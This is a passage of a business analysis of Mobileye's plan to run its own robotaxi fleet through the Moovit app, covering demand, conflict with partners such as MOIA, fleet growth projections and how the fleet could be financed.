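Moovit is an Israeli app for planning journeys, mainly by public transport. Intel bought it in 2020 for about $900 million, and it is now part of Mobileye. Moovit will provide the booking app and the software that matches cars with passengers, manages the fleet and combines robotaxi rides with other transport.

Mobileye says Moovit serves more than 1.7 billion users in over 3,500 cities. The Next Web's *Mobileye puts self-driving tech in 230 million cars* notes that a new operator would need years to reach that many people. But the worldwide number is of little use to a service in one American city. On the July call, Shashua said Mobileye would add its logo to Moovit's US app, which he described as having "hundreds of thousands of consumer users".

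That is probably enough for the first fleet. If each car makes 16 trips a day, as Waymo's do, 100 cars need only 1,600 bookings a day. A fleet of 17,000 would need about 1.9 million bookings a week, nearly four times the number of trips Waymo provides now and far more than Moovit's current American users could make.

Moovit's users may also be the wrong customers. Someone who uses Moovit to catch a bus wants a cheap trip, while Mobileye's revenue forecast implies an average fare of roughly $22. ABI Research's *A Strategic Full-Circle for Mobileye* is more optimistic about these users, because a robotaxi could cover one part of a longer journey by train or bus. But these trips would be short, so each would bring in less money.

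Moovit is taking on this larger role with fewer staff. In late July it was cutting 30 percent of its workforce, according to Globes' *Mobileye unit Moovit shedding 30% of workforce* (2026). The cuts are in the business that sells to other companies, and the remaining staff will form joint teams with Mobileye's engineers. This gives Moovit a clearer purpose than it has had for years, but it also means giving up existing customers for a service that has no passengers yet.

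### The plan that Mobileye abandoned

Mobileye has tried this strategy before. ABI Research, a technology research firm, traces it to 2019, when many in the industry expected driverless vehicles to soon start replacing private cars. Intel bought Moovit to bring passengers to vehicles with Mobileye's system. In 2021 Mobileye and the car rental company Sixt announced a robotaxi service in Munich that would start in 2022 and take bookings through Moovit, but it never became a commercial service.

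According to ABI Research, interest then shifted from driverless cars to systems that share the driving with a person. Mobileye put more effort into SuperVision and Chauffeur for private cars and left robotaxi fleets to its customers. Moovit became "something of an awkward appendage", with no obvious connection to the rest of the company.

Shashua's explanation is more about money. He said Mobileye had considered running a whole service a few years earlier but chose "the safer route of being a technology supplier". At the time, every developer had to pay for its own specially adapted vehicle, and nobody knew how much a robotaxi would earn.

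Both accounts are plausible, but neither includes the fact that Drive was not ready. A service in 2022 would have needed a system that could drive without a human, and the new plan needs one too. Mobileye still had not shown such a system in public operation in late 2026.

### Why Mobileye changed its mind

Shashua gave analysts several reasons for returning to the idea. Manufacturers now offer vehicles that are ready for Level 4 systems, and Mobileye can develop the passenger and fleet software more cheaply by using modern AI and Moovit's existing work. He also considers the choice of sensors and computers largely settled. Regulation has also eased, and Quartz notes that the Trump administration has simplified the rules for vehicles without steering wheels or brake pedals.

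The other companies' services have also shown that people will pay for driverless rides. Shashua said competitors' robotaxis take in $100,000 to $200,000 a year each, and he considers his own estimate of $125,000 conservative.

He added that the leaders had grown more slowly than expected, which leaves Mobileye "ample time" to prepare. When an analyst asked why they were slow, he guessed that their costs were too high and said Mobileye could grow faster because its costs are lower. He may be right, but companies with far more money and driverless experience may also have grown slowly because of problems a cheaper car does not solve, such as depots, permits and unusual road situations. By the time Mobileye has 100 cars on the road, Waymo will probably have many more than the 4,500 it had in November 2026.

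Mobileye also expects its own service to speed up the adoption of Drive and give the company experience in running a fleet. In October, Shashua said the aim was to add recurring revenue to the "capital-light" business of supplying systems, according to Globes. At $125,000 per car a year, 17,000 cars would bring in $2.1 billion, slightly more than Mobileye's whole revenue in 2026. Volkswagen's planned 100,000 vans would bring Mobileye about $2.5 billion at the rate implied by Shashua's figures. The two sums would not be equally profitable, because Mobileye would have to pay for the vehicles and their upkeep in its own service.

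Of the reasons for Mobileye to run its own robotaxis, control over timing best fits its recent history. ABI Research argues that a partnership moves only as fast as its slowest member. Most carmakers treat robotaxis as secondary to selling cars, and ride-hailing companies worry about bad publicity after an accident. Mobileye's experience with Volkswagen supports this, because MOIA's trouble finding investors could slow the spread of Drive.

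Customers can also leave. The Next Web cites Verne, a Croatian company that planned a robotaxi service in Zagreb with Mobileye's system but switched to the Chinese developer Pony.ai before opening. Mobileye's own service cannot switch to another supplier. But if Verne switched to avoid waiting for Drive, owning the service would not have helped Mobileye, which would have been waiting for the same software.

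Keeping a safety driver in a car for 16 hours a day, at an assumed $25 an hour, would cost $146,000 a year, which is more than Shashua expects the car to earn. Mobileye could afford this for 100 cars, but it has no reason to buy thousands until they can run without safety drivers.

### Competing with its own customers

The plan's obvious drawback is that Mobileye may compete with the companies it supplies. The Next Web writes that running a service "breaks that neutrality", which had made Mobileye an acceptable partner to almost everyone, and Quartz reports the same concern from CNBC.

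Mobileye's plan to run its own robotaxis creates little conflict with most of its customers, since most buy basic driver assistance and few run taxis. The conflict is mainly with the companies that want to use Drive commercially: Volkswagen's MOIA, the shuttle maker Holon, and ride-hailing partners such as Uber and Lyft.

MOIA has the most to lose. If Mobileye sells complete driverless cars to operators, as Shashua suggested it might, it will offer the same buyers a package similar to MOIA's. MOIA would then depend on a competitor for the most important part of its product.

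Price would be a particular worry. Shashua's figures imply that Mobileye receives about $25,000 a year for each robotaxi it equips. At 16 trips a day, that is about $4.30 per trip, which MOIA or its local partner has to recover from fares or subsidies. Mobileye would pay no such fee on its own cars, so it could charge passengers less. Every ride it took from a customer's van would reduce the fee it earns from that van, which weakens its incentive to undercut customers. It would still have some incentive, because it earns five times as much revenue from a car it runs itself.

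Customers might also wonder whose cars Mobileye will fix first when a fault affects both fleets, since its engineers will be under pressure to get the company's own cars moving. As the supplier, Mobileye may also learn how often customers' vehicles run and in which districts, which would help it plan competing launches. Contracts can limit both problems, but the terms of Mobileye's robotaxi agreements are mostly secret.

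Mobileye replies that the service adds to its supply business, and Shashua said in the announcement that it would extend the company's partnerships rather than replace them. Mobileye has a decent argument, since it could find faults in its own fleet before they reach customers, and a working service would advertise Drive better than any test result. MOIA would benefit from both.

Joseph Spak, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked in July how customers had reacted to the news. Shashua said the response was positive overall, because the plan shows that Mobileye is "doubling down" on robotaxis and the driving system at their core. Volkswagen, Uber and Lyft do not appear to have commented publicly, so the only account of their reaction comes from Shashua, who has the most reason to describe it favorably. Customers that have spent years fitting Drive to their vehicles also have little to gain from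 disagreeing with Mobileye in public. A new order for Drive from a company that runs its own fleet would be much better evidence that customers accept the plan.

A developer can compete with a partner and still work with it, as Waymo does with Uber. Waymo relies on Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta but uses its own in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. ABI Research recommends this approach to Mobileye, and Shashua has described a similar plan in which Mobileye would run everything in some places and join a ride-hailing network or license the vehicle in others. Dividing the business by territory would avoid the most direct clashes with partners.

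But Uber accepts a competitor's cars because Waymo has a large driverless fleet that passengers want. Mobileye will not have that bargaining power until Drive works without a human, and its customers are gaining alternatives. Volkswagen has already shown a version of its van with Nvidia's hardware. Until June 2026, Mobileye could also tell robotaxi companies that, unlike Tesla or Waymo, it would not compete with them for passengers.

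### From 100 cars to 17,000

Growing from 100 cars to 17,000 in five years means multiplying the fleet by 170, or by about 2.8 each year at a steady rate. In July Shashua gave the size of the first fleet as 100 to 200 cars. Starting from 200 would lower the yearly factor to about 2.4.

Tesla has grown faster than this from a small base. By a volunteer project's count, it went from about a dozen robotaxis to more than 1,300 in under 18 months. But Tesla makes its own cars, while Mobileye has to buy them and have another company fit the equipment.

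The first years look manageable, but nearly all the difficulty comes at the end. At this rate Mobileye would have about 2,200 cars after three years and would pass Waymo's present fleet during the fourth. In the fifth year it would have to add almost 11,000 more cars, or 30 every day, each of which would need a place to charge and someone to clean it.

The table shows the cost of the new cars, assuming $100,000 each, slightly above the price Shashua expects. It also shows what the fleet might earn after running costs if new cars join evenly through the year. The higher estimate uses his revenue figure of $125,000 and assumes running costs of $40,000, based on his phrase "a few tens of thousands". The lower estimate assumes revenue of $100,000, the bottom of the range he gave for competitors, and running costs of $70,000.

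| Year | Cars at year end | Cost of new cars ($ million) | Higher earnings ($ million) | Lower earnings ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 18 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 780 | 50 | 45 | 16 |
| 3 | 2,180 | 140 | 126 | 44 |
| 4 | 6,090 | 391 | 351 | 124 |
| 5 | 17,000 | 1,091 | 981 | 346 |
| Total | | 1,690 | 1,519 | 536 |

If Shashua's numbers are right, each car pays for itself in about 14 months, and Mobileye would need only about $170 million beyond the fleet's earnings to buy vehicles over the five years. With the lower earnings, a car takes more than three years to pay for itself, and Mobileye would need about $1.15 billion. Both totals leave out depots, launches in new cities and further work on Drive.

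Shashua's estimates are untested because Mobileye has never run a robotaxi service. Waymo has, and it still loses money despite strong demand. Part of that loss comes from developing the driving system, work Mobileye already does for its customers, but part comes from the cost of things Mobileye has yet to buy.

### Paying for the fleet

The full fleet would cost about $1.7 billion, a little more than the $1.5 billion in cash and deposits that Mobileye held in October 2026. In July, Dan Levy of Barclays pointed out that other companies had found this kind of growth extremely expensive, and asked how Mobileye would avoid that.

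Shashua answered that Mobileye could pay for the first 10,000 to 20,000 vehicles from its reserves and five years of operating cash. He expected about $350 million of that cash a year, which is in line with the $303 million generated in the first nine months of 2026. Five years would bring in $1.75 billion, for a total of about $3.25 billion with the reserves, which in theory would be enough.

Mobileye has other uses for the same money, though. It is developing humanoid robots and has approved a share buyback of up to $250 million, enough for 2,500 robotaxis. The new Israeli research grants raise its reported profit immediately, but the cash for 2026 won't start to arrive until 2028. A large reserve also reassures carmakers that Mobileye will still be around to support a car model in ten years. Spending most of it on taxis would make Mobileye a riskier supplier, even for carmakers that have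 no interest in robotaxis.

Mobileye will therefore probably raise outside money if the fleet grows beyond a few thousand cars. Shashua said there were many ways to do so and that Mobileye would look into them "when the time comes". The company could borrow, since its liabilities at the end of June were only about $620 million, mostly unpaid bills and staff costs. It could also lease the cars from an investor. Either would spread the cost over the cars' working lives, but a lender will want to know what a used robotaxi would be worth if the service failed, and there is little evidence of that yet.

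Selling shares looks unattractive at the current price. To raise $1.7 billion at October's market value of $6 billion, Mobileye would have to issue new shares equal to about 28 percent of the existing ones. If Intel bought none, its stake would fall from 77 to about 60 percent. Intel would still control Mobileye, which matters because Mobileye expects its research grants to fall by about half, or $100 million a year, if Intel loses control.

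The first 100 cars would cost about $10 million, less than 1 percent of Mobileye's revenue, and Shashua said their performance would determine how large a fleet the company wants. Tom Narayan of RBC asked whether Mobileye had deliberately limited its target to 17,000 robotaxis to leave room for customers, given outside forecasts of 300,000 to 500,000 in the United States. Shashua did not accept those forecasts and said Mobileye was open to expanding further. The target is best read as an ambition that Mobileye can still drop without losing much money. In July the company added the service to its list of risks for investors, warning that it "may not proceed as expected".

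### The promised investor day

Mobileye said in June that it would explain the commercial, technical and operational sides of the plan at a US investor event before the end of 2026. By early December there was no public sign that the event had taken place.

Shashua had given some financial details on the July call. He said Mobileye "more or less" knew which city it would use, but the company had still not named the city, the vehicle, the installer or any source of outside funding. With the first cars due in 2027, those contracts should be close to final.

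The search for a new chief executive may be delaying the event. Whoever takes the job will have to build this business and find partners for it, and Mobileye may not want to give investors a detailed five-year plan before that person has seen it.
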